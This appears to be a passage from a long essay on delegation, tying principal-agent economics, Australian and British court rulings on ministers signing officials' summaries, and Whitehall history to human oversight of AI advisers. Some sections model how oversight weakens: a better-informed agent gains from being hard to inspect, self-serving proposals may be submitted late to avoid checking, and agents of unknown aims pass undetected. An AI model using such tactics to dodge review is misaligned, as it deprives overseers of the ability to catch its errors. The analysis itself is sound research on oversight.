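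*Truthful AI Advisors* treats cheap talk as the natural benchmark for language models because they usually give advice after seeing the relevant material and cannot commit beforehand to a reporting rule that outsiders could verify. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the calculating official with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a program that adjusts its messages according to the rewards they bring. When its rewards matched the decision-maker's interests, the algorithm learned to send informative messages even from an uninformative start. Its messages kept cycling when the interests did not match, but on average they conveyed more than any stable arrangement between two fully rational parties would have. That is encouraging, but the model assumes that the decision-maker always responds in the best way to the current messages. A human who had learned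 what the adviser's "high" meant last month might well misread it this month.

### Why a better adviser ends up in charge

Checking an adviser's work is usually possible but takes time, and Aghion and Tirole build their model around the effort it requires. An agent examines several projects that look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability e. The principal can also investigate and learns their worth with probability E, but a higher E takes more effort. An informed principal picks the best project and ignores the agent. An uninformed principal accepts whatever the agent proposes, and if the agent has nothing to propose, no project goes ahead.

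Suppose the right project is worth 1 to the principal and a project that suits only the agent is worth 0. Congruence is 0.9, so the two favour the same project nine times in ten. If checking costs E²/2, the principal's expected payoff is E + 0.9(1 − E)e − E²/2. More checking raises benefits at the rate 1 − 0.9e and costs at the rate E, so the best level is E = 1 − 0.9e. The table compares an agent who is informed half the time (e = 0.5) with one who is informed 95% of the time (e = 0.95).

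| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal checks successfully and chooses (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| Agent's proposal goes through ((1 − E)e) | 22.5% | 81% |
| of which good only for the agent | about 2% | about 8% |
| Nothing happens | 22.5% | 4% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The second row is the agent's real authority, which rises from under a quarter of decisions to more than four fifths. This happens only because the agent has become better informed and the principal sensibly checks less often. The agent has not lied, hidden anything or tried to gain influence. More congruence also increases the agent's real authority. If the better-informed agent's congruence had been 0.5 instead of 0.9, the principal would have checked about half the time and the agent would have had real authority over 45% of decisions.

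These changes leave the principal better off overall. But the share of decisions that wrongly went the agent's way has risen from about 2% to about 8%, and the principal catches fewer of them. Someone who counted only the mistakes that got through would conclude that oversight had deteriorated, even though overall results had never been better.

These sums hold the agent's knowledge fixed. In the full model the agent also decides how hard to work, and works less if the principal is likely to intervene. Suppose the agent gains 1 when its proposal goes through and effort e costs it e²/2, so it chooses e = 1 − E. If the checking cost is the same as before, the only equilibrium is for the principal to investigate everything and the agent to do nothing, which gives the principal a payoff of 0.5. If the checking cost doubles, the principal checks about 9% of the time, the agent is informed about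 91% of the time, and the principal's payoff rises to 0.83. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a well-designed organisation always gives its managers somewhat too many subordinates to supervise. Overload makes a manager's promise not to interfere believable, whereas a manager who promises to go and play golf can always come back.

Whether this applies depends on what checking is for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones about embezzlement or tax fraud, where everybody knows beforehand which actions are wrong and more checking makes the agent behave better. In their model, the agent's job is to find something good that nobody has specified, and more checking discourages the search. An official who approves expense claims fits the first kind of model, and an official who designs a new benefit fits the second. Much of the disagreement about whether to watch experts closely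 probably comes from people having different tasks in mind.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can choose to hand over background information that would make the principal's checking easier. The agent gains from doing so only if congruence, this time meaning the chance that the principal's favourite suits the agent, is greater than the agent's own chance of being informed. At a congruence of 0.9, an agent who is informed half the time gains by helping the principal check. An agent who is informed 95% of the time does not, since it already gets its way and an informed principal would occasionally overrule it. A better-informed adviser therefore has less reason to make itself easy to inspect, even if its aims are the same. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that an agent might submit a proposal that serves only itself late, when there is no time to investigate.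 A principal would then be wise to give late proposals extra attention.

The theory is hard to test because real authority is hard to observe. One could count how often superiors overrule subordinates, but Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates avoid making proposals they expect to be overruled. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. Experiments on working politicians test the predictions about who defers to whom more directly.

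### When the human stops trying

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the same model to an employer with both a human worker and an AI. The AI does the employer's checking. It finds the best project with probability E at no extra cost and recommends it faithfully. The human is the agent, who has somewhat different preferences from the employer and has to make an effort to learn anything. The paper's examples are a lorry driver who may want to drive through a friend's town for lunch, and a hiring manager who may discriminate but can also notice things about an applicant that are not in the CV.

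If the AI has the final say, the human's effort matters only in the cases in which the AI comes up empty. The better the AI, the rarer those cases, and the more the human is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". With the simplest effort cost, the human's chance of being informed is just 1 − E, and the employer's payoff is E + (1 − E)² × congruence. At a congruence of 0.8:

| AI finds the answer | Human is informed | Employer's payoff |
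|---|---|---|
| never (no AI) | 100% | 0.80 |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

An AI that finds the right answer half the time, and never gives a wrong one, leaves the employer worse off than no AI. The employer breaks even only when the AI finds the right answer 75% of the time. An employer who must choose between an AI that finds it 10% of the time and one that finds it 30% of the time does better with the 10% version. Athey and colleagues call this choice "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI" for cases in which the human has the final say. The employer biases it towards options the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid falling back on them.

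The result depends on its assumptions. If the human and the employer disagree a lot, as at a congruence of 0.5, or if the human's effort barely responds to the quality of the AI, every improvement in the AI helps the employer. A perfect AI is best in every case. The paper contains no data on how much people really slacken. *Unreliable AI* is also an odd remedy in practice, since an employer who can degrade the AI can often find a more direct way to keep people attentive. Still, the dip in the middle of the table suggests that the dangerous period is when the AI is good enough for people to relax but can't yet replace them.

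Someone who approves work on the strength of an AI evaluator is Aghion and Tirole's principal in relation to the AI, checking less as the adviser improves, and the human in Athey and colleagues' model in relation to an employer or the public, making an effort nobody else sees. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses the relationship with the employer when the AI is uneven, meaning very reliable on some tasks and poor on others that look similar. Workers who hand a task to the AI save effort while the organisation bears the errors, so they delegate too much, and the problem gets worse as the AI becomes more uneven. Managers see good average benchmark scores and order staff to use the tool. Quality then fails on marginal tasks, and staff develop informal rules about where the tool is safe.

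### Good advice that ends the search

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models decision-makers who receive free, accurate information from an AI, choose how much effort to spend finding out more, and then act. It measures the quality of the final decision without counting that effort. AI advice never lowers that quality when there are only two possibilities to tell apart, such as sick or healthy, but it can when there are three.

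In the example, a treatment is worth 3 to severe patients (10% of the total), 1 to low-risk patients (30%) and −3 to a third group, whom it seriously harms (60%). Tests that remove more uncertainty cost more. A clinician without an AI runs some tests on everyone and ends up treating about 86% of the severe patients, 44% of the low-risk patients and hardly any of the third group. The average benefit is about 0.36 per patient.

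Suppose the clinician now has an AI that identifies every severe patient without error and does nothing else. All the severe patients get treated, which yields an average benefit of 0.30 across all patients. Of the rest, treatment would slightly help one in three and harm two in three. Testing to tell them apart is no longer worth the effort, so the clinician stops testing and treats none of them. The average benefit falls from 0.36 to 0.30, even though the AI made no mistakes. The clinician still has good reason to be satisfied, because they save a great deal of effort.

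Chen and colleagues also show that wherever some AI advice does harm, there is a way to improve it gradually that makes decisions worse before it makes them better, like the dip in Athey and colleagues' model. Making the advice easier to interpret can also lower the quality of decisions, which casts doubt on the common view that clear explanations remedy over-reliance on AI. Clinicians in this model do not misjudge or over-trust anything. They stop searching when it is no longer worth the effort to them, even though more searching may still benefit the patient.

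So far there is little field evidence to compare with these models. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which extends Aghion and Tirole's framework to pairs of humans and AI systems at work, collected research on AI in the workplace and found only nine direct pieces of evidence about who holds decision authority.

### Does control matter apart from its results?

In all these models, control matters only for the payoff it brings. When the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model becomes better informed, the share of cases the principal decides personally falls from 55% to 14.5%, while the payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Someone who agrees with Estlund that knowing best does not make you boss would want to count the loss of control against that gain, at least when the principal is a legislature or a minister acting for voters.

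Ordinary people seem to notice the loss of control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of public services in tax, welfare and bail decisions, some run by humans and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both dropped sharply when the descriptions emphasized that officials could not assess the AI's decisions, that the state could not easily stop using it, or that citizens could not contest the outcome. This does not settle the philosophical question, since respondents did not have to say how much worse a service they would accept to keep control of it. People may also feel more or less in control than they are.

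The models also leave out how hard it is to resume checking. Aghion and Tirole's principal can go from checking 14.5% of the time back to 55% whenever that is worthwhile, but a ministry that has let its own analysts go cannot. Some checking may therefore be worthwhile even when the adviser is excellent, because it preserves the ministry's ability to check later.

### Advisers whose aims nobody knows

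In each model, the principal knows a crucial fact about the agent. Miller and Moe's committee knows that the bureau wants a bigger budget, the minister in cheap talk knows that the bias is exactly 0.1, and Aghion and Tirole's principal knows the congruence. Athey and colleagues assume that the AI shares the employer's goals, except where they introduce a bias of known size. A principal who gets this fact wrong does badly without noticing. Suppose the principal with the well-informed agent believes congruence is 0.9 when it is 0.5. The principal checks 14.5% of the time, expects a payoff of 0.87 and gets 0.54. Knowing the truth, the principal would have checked 52.5% of the time and got 0.61. The agent's proposals go through as often as a trustworthy agent's would, so the principal can't detect the mistake from the number of approvals.

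An organisation that uses a commercial AI adviser often did not choose the adviser's aims. Park describes three levels of control: the vendor sets the system's priorities in training, the organisation writes instructions within the limits these set, and the user asks the questions. To see how tight the limits are, Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta twenty business decisions with two options each, and changed the circumstances in ways that could legitimately favour the other option. Meta's model was available both before and after the training that instils such priorities, and it was much less able to change its recommendation afterwards. The training also changed which stakeholders it ranked first. Some of this rigidity is deliberate and desirable, since it prevents harmful advice. But a manager cannot work out the adviser's congruence from priorities that the vendor has not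 disclosed.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of agency to AI. It covers information, authority and loyalty, as well as agents that pass tasks on to other agents. The economic models above have one agent each. If an evaluator divides its work among several other agents, the principal needs to know something about the aims of all of them.

One response is to let the adviser earn its authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon 2026) proposes giving an AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, giving the rest of the weight to an independently validated method, and revising the split as evidence comes in. If the AI recommends investing 60% of a fund in shares, the validated method recommends 40% and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund invests 45%. The weight depends on the AI's record and the stakes, and the AI's stated confidence does not count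 as grounds for trust. In simulations, the scheme did better than five simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the validated method did better.

Like any judgement by track record, this works only when results arrive soon. It also needs an independent method to put the remaining weight on. Investors have both, but a person judging whether a new AI model is safe may have no established method.

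## Court rulings on ministers who sign what officials drafted

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy principal often does best to approve the agent's proposal without checking it. Judges in Britain and Australia have had to rule on whether ministers can lawfully approve proposals this way. Most of the cases were brought by people whom a minister had detained or ordered out of the country, and who argued that the minister had signed the decision without really making it.

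### Carltona and decisions in the minister's name

The starting point is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1943. Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and a civil servant in the ministry used them to take over a factory. The company argued that a commissioner should have made the decision personally. Lord Greene rejected this because ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). There had been thousands of requisitions, and the regulation could not have been intended to require a minister to consider each one.

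Under the Carltona principle, a responsible official's decision is in law the minister's own, whereas under delegation the official receives the power and uses it in his or her own name. Carltona makes the minister responsible because the minister has to answer to Parliament for the decision. It does not establish who weighed the evidence, and usually the minister did not. Decisions that reach the minister, such as the forty submissions in a red box, are the exceptions. *The Gerry Adams judgment*, a commentary from the barristers at Landmark Chambers, points out that officials make countless decisions in a secretary of state's name without ever asking for the secretary of state's opinion.

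Parliament can require a minister to decide personally without saying so explicitly. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to intern Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation let a junior minister sign such orders, but only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that the person was involved in terrorism. There was no evidence that the secretary of state, William Whitelaw, had looked at the case. Adams tried to escape twice and served sentences for the attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 opinion in which the attorney general's legal adviser said a court would probably require the secretary of state to consider each case personally.

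The UK Supreme Court agreed with that opinion and quashed the convictions. Lord Kerr relied on the legislation's use of separate paragraphs for making an order and signing it, on the gravity of the power, and on his view that the burden of considering each order personally was manageable. Merlyn Rees, who was secretary of state from March 1974, considered every order himself. Courts had earlier allowed junior ministers to fix life prisoners' minimum terms, but there were 274 of those cases in 1990 alone.

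The British government thinks the Adams ruling was wrong. In a November 2025 statement on the UK Parliament website, it called Carltona "a vital principle for Government" and defended two clauses of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill that would reverse the ruling retrospectively. It was still arguing for the bill in May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 19th May 2026* (2026).

### A summary that left out the uranium

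Australian judges have examined more closely what a minister must do when using a power personally. In the leading case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, a mining company had found a rich uranium deposit, Ranger 68, on land in the Northern Territory that Aboriginal claimants were seeking. Wentworth (1986) reports that at the public inquiry into the claim, the company's witness was vague about the site and gave the impression that it was in the middle of a larger block. The commissioner therefore thought that a grant would do the company limited harm. In fact the deposit lay in the block's eastern corner, inside the area he recommended granting.

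The company then told the minister where the deposit was and asked him to leave it out of the grant. The ministry changed hands twice before Mr Holding, the new minister, made the decision. He worked from a departmental summary that mentioned neither Ranger 68 nor the company's letters, and he approved the grant.

In 1986 the High Court unanimously ruled against the minister. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't read all the papers and may rely on a summary, and he thought that leaving out a trivial fact would do no harm. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the decision is unlawful. Justice Mason, also quoted in the digest *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, thought it would be strange to let a minister ignore what he actually or constructively knew and rely on material that might be "incomplete,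 inaccurate or misleading". Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing, which here included what was in the department's files.

On Justice Brennan's reasoning, the company could still have lost. The minister was entitled to refuse the late information, since the company had not adequately explained its earlier silence, or to give the company's losses no weight on broad policy grounds. But he had to make that choice himself, and he could not because he did not know there was one to make. This is the problem Weber described with official information, since the ministry had the decisive fact but the minister did not. Peko-Wallsend could discover the omission because it had written the letters that were left out.

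### What it means to consider something

Some statutes explicitly require the minister to "consider" a document. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia dealt with a law that let the minister protect Aboriginal sites from injury or desecration, but only after he had considered a report and the public's representations attached to it. One issue, according to the catchwords, was whether a female minister could have acted if a representation had to be kept secret from a male minister. The minister lost his appeal.

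Chief Justice Black held that considering a document takes "an active intellectual process directed at that representation or submission". Staff could sort the representations, group those in common form and summarise technical papers, but the minister would have to read some of them himself, such as one that contained photographs. Justice Burchett wrote that a minister may have help in finding out what is in the documents but cannot simply rely on other people's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel wrote that a "mere summary" would not do, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view. But further on in the same judgment she said that he need not read each representation personally, provided his staff gave him a full account. Later courts have quoted either passage, depending on which suited the case.

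Time was the deciding issue in a case the following year. The minister's adviser had read a set of representations over Easter, which would take some days, but there was no sign that the adviser had discussed them with the minister or that the minister had received them. The minister signed reasons stating that he had obtained the report with the representations attached, but the court found that he had not considered them.

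### Forty-three minutes

Time was again decisive in the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi had come to Australia aged seven and twelve, and the immigration minister had cancelled their visas, partly over their links to motorcycle gangs. On 14 December 2016 the court set those decisions aside and ordered staff to release both men from immigration detention immediately. The department had expected to lose and had been preparing new papers. The day before the ruling, an official had told the prison holding Mr Taulahi that the department was "likely to take immediate action to re-cancel his visa". The evening went as follows.

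| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:15 pm | The court sets aside the first cancellations and orders the men's release |
| 7:37 pm | The department emails the Carrascalao file, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7:43 pm | It emails the Taulahi file, about 330 pages |
| 7:49 pm | The minister's aide texts: "I should have it sorted in 40 min" |
| 8:03 pm | The aide reports typing errors in the Carrascalao papers |
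| 8:08 pm | The department sends a corrected version |
| 8:18 pm | The minister cancels Mr Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | The minister cancels Mr Carrascalao's visa |

The judges allowed five minutes for printing and calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases. If he took them one after the other, he had 13 minutes for Mr Carrascalao's.

The judges held that the minister had at least to understand the department's two submissions, review two sets of draft reasons and decide whether he needed to open any attachments. They did not expect anyone to read 700 pages. The submissions and reasons came to about 40 pages, which a fast reader could get through in 43 minutes. But the draft reasons repeatedly recorded that the minister had "considered", "accepted" or "had regard to" something, and the judges took each such phrase to describe a state of mind that he had to reach. They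 thought that nobody could do this properly in that time for decisions that would separate two men from their families, made under a power that only the minister could use and without any duty to hear the men first. The court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's release.

The papers were lopsided on the first of the four tests. Each decision page gave the minister four options, but the department had drafted reasons only for cancelling the visa. To choose another option, the minister would have had to ask for new reasons while the court's release order was already in force.

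The Federal Court of Australia also listed limits on the use of summaries. A materially deficient summary may show that the minister did not make the decision properly. Summarising an argument is riskier than summarising a fact, because the argument may lose its force. If the department tells the minister to look at a document, the minister must take that into account. In this case the submissions had asked him to decide "after considering all of the material".

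### Eleven minutes, then an hour

Frederick Chetcuti came to Australia from Malta at age two and served 24 years for murdering his wife. The minister cancelled his visa in March 2017, then agreed that the court should quash the decision. On 14 August an official put a new file of about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 am. At 10:14 the department sent word that the court had quashed the first decision, and at 10:25 the minister signed a second cancellation.

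Chetcuti argued that the minister had started reading only after the message arrived and so had taken eleven minutes. The minister's lawyers answered that he could have had up to 69 minutes. The first judge said that eleven minutes would have been far too short, since one 46-page attachment had taken over 20 minutes to read. But Chetcuti had to prove when the minister started, and the judge thought he had not. Chetcuti appealed, mainly on this point, and the Federal Court of Australia quashed the second cancellation in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019).

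A new minister cancelled the visa for the third time on the day of that judgment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020) recounts that the written record now gave a starting time, 1 pm the day before, which the 2017 record had not. The department had probably learned what courts look for. The evidence suggested that the minister had spent about an hour on the decision, and the judge dismissed Chetcuti's challenge. Chetcuti's lawyer had sent new material more than two hours before the minister signed, and the judge thought the minister knew of it. But the duty to decide on the most current information did not apply, because this power let the minister act without hearing the visa holder.

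The litigation got Chetcuti more of a minister's attention, but the decision was the same. The judges would not consider whether the decision was right, because that would have made them the decision-makers. The judges in Carrascalao's case emphasised the same limit on their role.

### When the summary is enough

The High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) concerned an American whose visa the department had cancelled under a mandatory rule. Joseph McQueen asked the minister to restore it and sent 213 pages, including a handwritten plea, letters from his partner and children, and a parole board's finding that he would not be an unacceptable risk to the community. The minister chose to decide the case himself, which meant McQueen could not appeal to a tribunal, as he could have if an official had decided it. The minister read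 a 13-page submission and 15 pages of draft reasons, and refused the request.

The evidence that the minister had made the decision included a photograph of a ring binder, open at the signed page, on somebody's lap in a car. In the reasons he signed, the minister stated that he had considered McQueen's representations and documents. The lower courts did not believe that he had read them, and by the final appeal his lawyers no longer disputed this.

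Four lower-court judges had ruled for McQueen, one at trial and three on appeal. They thought that a person pleading to go on living in a country needs the decision-maker to see the plea itself, in his own words and handwriting, because a summary contains only what a third party has selected. All seven High Court judges disagreed. They held that if the material is suitable for summary, and the summary is accurate and gives a full account of the essential content, it is "lawful for the Minister to read the summary and nothing more". They accepted that the handwriting might have left a different impression, but held that this did not make the decision unlawful. They also confirmed that a minister may adopt reasons an official drafted, as long as they really are the minister's reasons.

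It is now fairly clear that a minister who uses a power personally need not read everything, but must have an adequate summary and think about it. Parliament can require more for a particular power. The department's mistakes count as the minister's, so a court can overturn a decision the minister made in good faith if the summary was bad.

This seems a sensible rule for a busy government. The lower courts could not say how much of the 213 pages the minister would have had to read, and a duty that vague mostly encourages people to sign that they have complied. Still, the minister in McQueen signed a false statement about what he had considered, and this did not change the result.

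### Who can tell whether a summary is adequate

The minister is badly placed to judge the summary, because the only sure way to find an omission is to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. The officials who wrote the summary can check it, but they are unlikely to look for facts they have already decided are unimportant. That leaves the person affected and the court to find omissions.

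The person affected knows what he or she sent in. Peko-Wallsend could name the missing fact at once, but McQueen could not, and two High Court of Australia judges, Jagot and Beech-Jones, treated this as decisive. They held that the challenger must identify something in the original representations so important that, without it, the minister had not considered them at all. Differences in wording, tone or emotional effect would not be enough.

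This check fails when the affected person has contributed nothing. Mr Taulahi's lawyers emailed their arguments to the department at 6:12 pm on the night of the second cancellation, and nobody opened them until the next morning. The court held that officials had no duty to watch the mailbox after hours. The check also doesn't help with most of the papers in a red box, because they are not about one person. If a brief on pensions leaves out the cheapest option, no pensioner has a letter to compare it with, and there may be no one with grounds to sue.

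Courts have to infer how closely a minister considered a decision from the evidence officials leave behind. In the Carrascalao case the minister had written the time beside his signature, and the rest came from officials' emails, text messages and affidavits. Some of this was in evidence only because the chief justice had demanded to know why staff had not released the men as ordered. Neither the minister nor his chief of staff testified, and the judges said this allowed them to draw the unfavourable inference more confidently. Inattention would have been much harder to prove if the department had kept worse records, or if the minister had left the file on his desk for a day before signing it unread.

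### Summaries written by software

*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to British government lawyers on 5 November 2025, considers whether these rules carry over to machines. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said public bodies cannot assume that a power Carltona extends to officials also extends to an automated system. Nor can they assume that a statute allowing delegation to a human allows it to a machine, since the legislators will very often not have had software in mind. The question for a public body, he said, is "do I have the legal power to make decisions in this way at all?"

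Sales gave his view in a lecture, which does not bind courts, and he did not claim that Carltona could never cover software. There is a case that it should. Lord Greene's main reason was the volume of decisions, and a department that must decide a million benefit claims needs more help than one that requisitioned factories. The minister could answer to Parliament for a program's decisions as for an assistant secretary's. Courts also read old statutes as "always speaking", so they can apply to things their drafters never imagined. Under Lord Kerr's approach in the Adams case, judges would look at each statute's wording and the gravity of the power, so they might let software decide a parking permit but not a detention.

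This argument is weakest on responsibility within the department. An assistant secretary can explain a decision, take instructions and lose their job. If a program's reasoning is opaque, the official in charge of it may be unable to explain its decisions to the minister. Sales wanted courts to be especially careful with explanations constructed after the decision when the accountable official cannot say why the system reached its result.

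Carltona may matter less when a minister decides and software only drafts the brief, as tools in Whitehall have begun to do. Sales thought that using AI to help an active human decision-maker might raise no significant issue about legal power. The McQueen judgment points the same way. Jagot and Beech-Jones held that Carltona was irrelevant there, because an official who prepares a summary does not exercise any part of the minister's power. On that reasoning, it should not matter who or what wrote the summary, provided it is accurate and complete.

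But the High Court of Australia also relied on an English judge's statement that the collective knowledge of a department's civil servants counts as the minister's own. If an official has checked an AI-written summary against the file, the summary is the department's in the ordinary way. If nobody has, the minister could still lawfully rely on it under McQueen, provided it happened to be accurate, but neither the minister nor the officials would know whether it was.

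Sales set a higher standard for automated systems than the Australian judges set for human drafters. He suggested that using such a system could be lawful if the human decision-makers can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. McQueen's minister would have failed the last test. Sales also worried that people might come to rely unthinkingly on the output, a risk he called "judgmental atrophy". A court can find out when a minister opened a file, and software could log this better than officials' text messages do. It would be much harder to prove that someone who had the file open for an hour had stopped exercising judgement. The timing cases are therefore of limited help in working out whether a duty to read would keep a human in charge of AI evaluators.

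Not knowing how an AI program works makes some of its outputs harder to challenge than others. A visa applicant wouldn't need that knowledge to find an omission in an AI-written summary, because they could compare it with the letters, as Peko-Wallsend did. But the Home Office once used a tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, and an applicant has nothing to compare a rating with. Sales thought challengers in such cases might need the program's code and expert witnesses, and could find it very difficult to build the evidence within the usual three-month limit. He suggested that courts extend the time and, where there are signs of a systemic fault, make the public body explain how its system works.

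## British ministers and their departments, from Crossman's diaries to AI-drafted briefs

Richard Crossman dictated a diary throughout his years in government, and it is much fuller evidence of a minister's working life than the emails and text messages the Australian judges used to work out what a minister did on one evening. Crossman had taught philosophy at Oxford before he became a Labour politician, and he was Britain's Minister of Housing and Local Government from October 1964 to August 1966. The government went to court to stop publication of the first volume of *The Diaries of a Cabinet Minister* but lost, and it came out in 1975, the year after he died.

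### Crossman at the Ministry of Housing

In opposition, Crossman had spoken for Labour on education and Michael Stewart had spoken on housing. When Labour won, the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, sent Crossman to housing and Stewart to education. Both men now faced officials who knew the subject far better than they did.

Within a week Crossman compared his room to a "padded cell" and himself to someone newly certified insane, whose nurses decided which visitors he could see. The nurses were the officials in his private office, who were entirely deferential, but he thought it would take a tremendous effort not to be taken over by them. His private secretary explained that he need not deal with every paper. If he moved one from the in-tray to the out-tray unmarked, the secretary would handle it and Crossman would never see it again. The offer was helpful to a busy minister, but it made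 leaving papers to officials the default.

Private secretaries are career civil servants whose next job depends on the department rather than the minister. Crossman saw that they looked after him and also made sure he behaved as Whitehall expected. The same few people told him what the department was doing and reported his thinking back to it.

Crossman's permanent secretary, the official who heads a department, was Dame Evelyn Sharp, who had held the post since 1955. Wilson had created a new Ministry of Land and Natural Resources and meant it to take over planning from Crossman's ministry. Crossman was willing to let planning go. Sharp was appalled. In Crossman's first days she lobbied the most senior officials in Whitehall, and she kept most of the planning powers where they were. Crossman came to think she had been right. But the ministry's powers were clearly a political matter, and Sharp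 had taken a firmer line on them than he had.

Crossman also described how little room cabinet committees left him. Before ministers met, a committee of officials from the same departments had usually agreed on a paper. He wrote that the job was often "pre-cooked" there, so that ministers could hardly reach any other conclusion. A minister could still object, but would be arguing against colleagues whose briefs all recommended the same thing. Of the four tests, this bears mainly on who sets the question and whether a minister can get another answer, since asking another department does not help much if its officials have already agreed with the minister's own officials.

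Crossman's diaries show a minister who could direct policy rather than one captured by his officials. He passed the Rent Act 1965, which gave private tenants more security and introduced "fair rents", with help from people outside the ministry, including the solicitor Arnold Goodman. Labour had made no detailed plans for local government, but he started a review of it that became a royal commission. In both cases he knew what he wanted, kept asking about it and had someone other than his officials to talk to. His officials also needed him, because only the minister could win money for housing in cabinet.

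The diaries are also one man's account of a long quarrel he rather enjoyed, and he meant to publish them. Crossman hoped to explain British government to his own generation as the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot had done for his, and he already believed that the textbooks overstated what ministers decide. The diaries are good evidence about the routines he described, such as the trays and the official committees, because he had little reason to invent them, but they are weaker evidence about his officials' motives. He could see that Sharp disagreed with him, but not whether she was protecting her territory or drawing on years of watching housing ministers come and go.

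Antony Jay and Jonathan Lynn drew on the diaries for the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*, which ran from 1980 to 1984. Its minister, Jim Hacker, arrives with plans for reform, and his permanent secretary, Sir Humphrey Appleby, defeats most of them without ever refusing an order. He delays, sends too much paper, or calls a proposal "courageous", which Hacker understands to mean that it will lose the election. Jay later said that the series also owed something to public choice theory, the school of economics to which Niskanen's budget-maximising bureaucrat belongs. The programme has shaped what the British expect of their civil servants, though it is not evidence of how they behave. Its premise that officials have their own aims and pursue them against the minister can be checked.

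### What ministers and officials told interviewers

The political scientist Bruce Headey interviewed about fifty current and former ministers, along with some civil servants, for *British Cabinet Ministers* (1974). He sorted the ministers by how they saw the job. Policy initiators, who were a minority, arrived with objectives of their own and tried to make the department pursue them. Policy selectors waited for officials to bring options and thought their duty was to choose well among them. Others saw the job mainly as managing the department, representing it to the outside world, or doing the minimum the post required.

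Civil servants told Headey that they wanted a minister who would make decisions promptly and win in cabinet, not the weak minister Sir Humphrey would prefer. A department with an indecisive minister gets nothing settled, and one whose minister loses arguments gets no money. But a minister can be decisive and win in cabinet while still being a selector, who can refuse proposals and may well send a paper back for another option, but leaves officials to define the problem. If most ministers choose to work this way, officials end up defining the problem without needing any tricks. Headey had to rely on ministers' own accounts, and politicians probably overstate how much they initiate, so there may have been even fewer initiators than he found.

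Three decades later, Edward Page and Bill Jenkins interviewed well over a hundred middle-ranking officials for *Policy Bureaucracy* (2005). These officials write the first draft of a regulation or work out who will qualify for a grant. They had a great deal of discretion, because they often had to turn a vague instruction into a policy without much supervision, and many of the details they settled were never put to a minister separately.

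Most of the time, the officials were trying to guess what the minister would want, and they did not describe using this freedom to pursue aims of their own. They studied speeches, the party manifesto and comments on earlier papers, and when they could not guess, they sent a question up and hoped for a "steer". Page and Jenkins call this invited authority, because the superior gives an order when the subordinate asks for one. For example, an official drafting licensing rules for landlords might have to decide whether someone who lets out one spare room needs a licence. If the minister has never considered the question, the official might remember that the minister once complained about burdens on small businesses, exempt such landlords, and mention the exemption near the end of the submission.

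The minister in that example gets roughly what he or she would have chosen, so congruence is high. The weakness is that officials decide when to ask, and an official who feels sure of the answer will not send the question up, but may be wrong. Officials who go by what the minister approved last year also return the minister's old opinions as new advice. People find it harder to notice a bad answer when it agrees with what they have said before.

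Page and Jenkins also found, contrary to what Weber would have expected, that British policy officials change jobs every few years and often know little about a subject when they start on it. The officials learn as they go, from files, colleagues and interest groups, and Page and Jenkins call the result improvised expertise. Romeo (2026) traced the idea of the generalist official to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave on 10 November as cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service. To end appointment by patronage, the 1854 report recommended recruitment by examination, promotion on merit and a uniform footing for first appointments.

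The official briefing a minister may therefore be another dilettante, who has had the subject for eighteen months. Such officials do know the official information in the files and how to get a paper through Whitehall, neither of which can be learned outside. Their lack of expertise can help the minister, because an outside specialist can often know more about the substance than the department does. But it may also mean that nobody in the room knows enough to see what the paper has missed.

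### Special advisers as the minister's own staff

Crossman's use of Goodman shows how a minister can benefit from someone who does not work for the department. When Crossman ran health and social security from 1968, he went further and brought in Brian Abel-Smith, a professor at the London School of Economics who had helped write Labour's pension plans a decade earlier. Abel-Smith knew as much about pensions as anyone in the ministry, so he could tell Crossman when an official objection was real and when the department simply preferred its own scheme. Few ministers have been better equipped to challenge their officials, although Labour lost the 1970 election before its pensions bill could become law.

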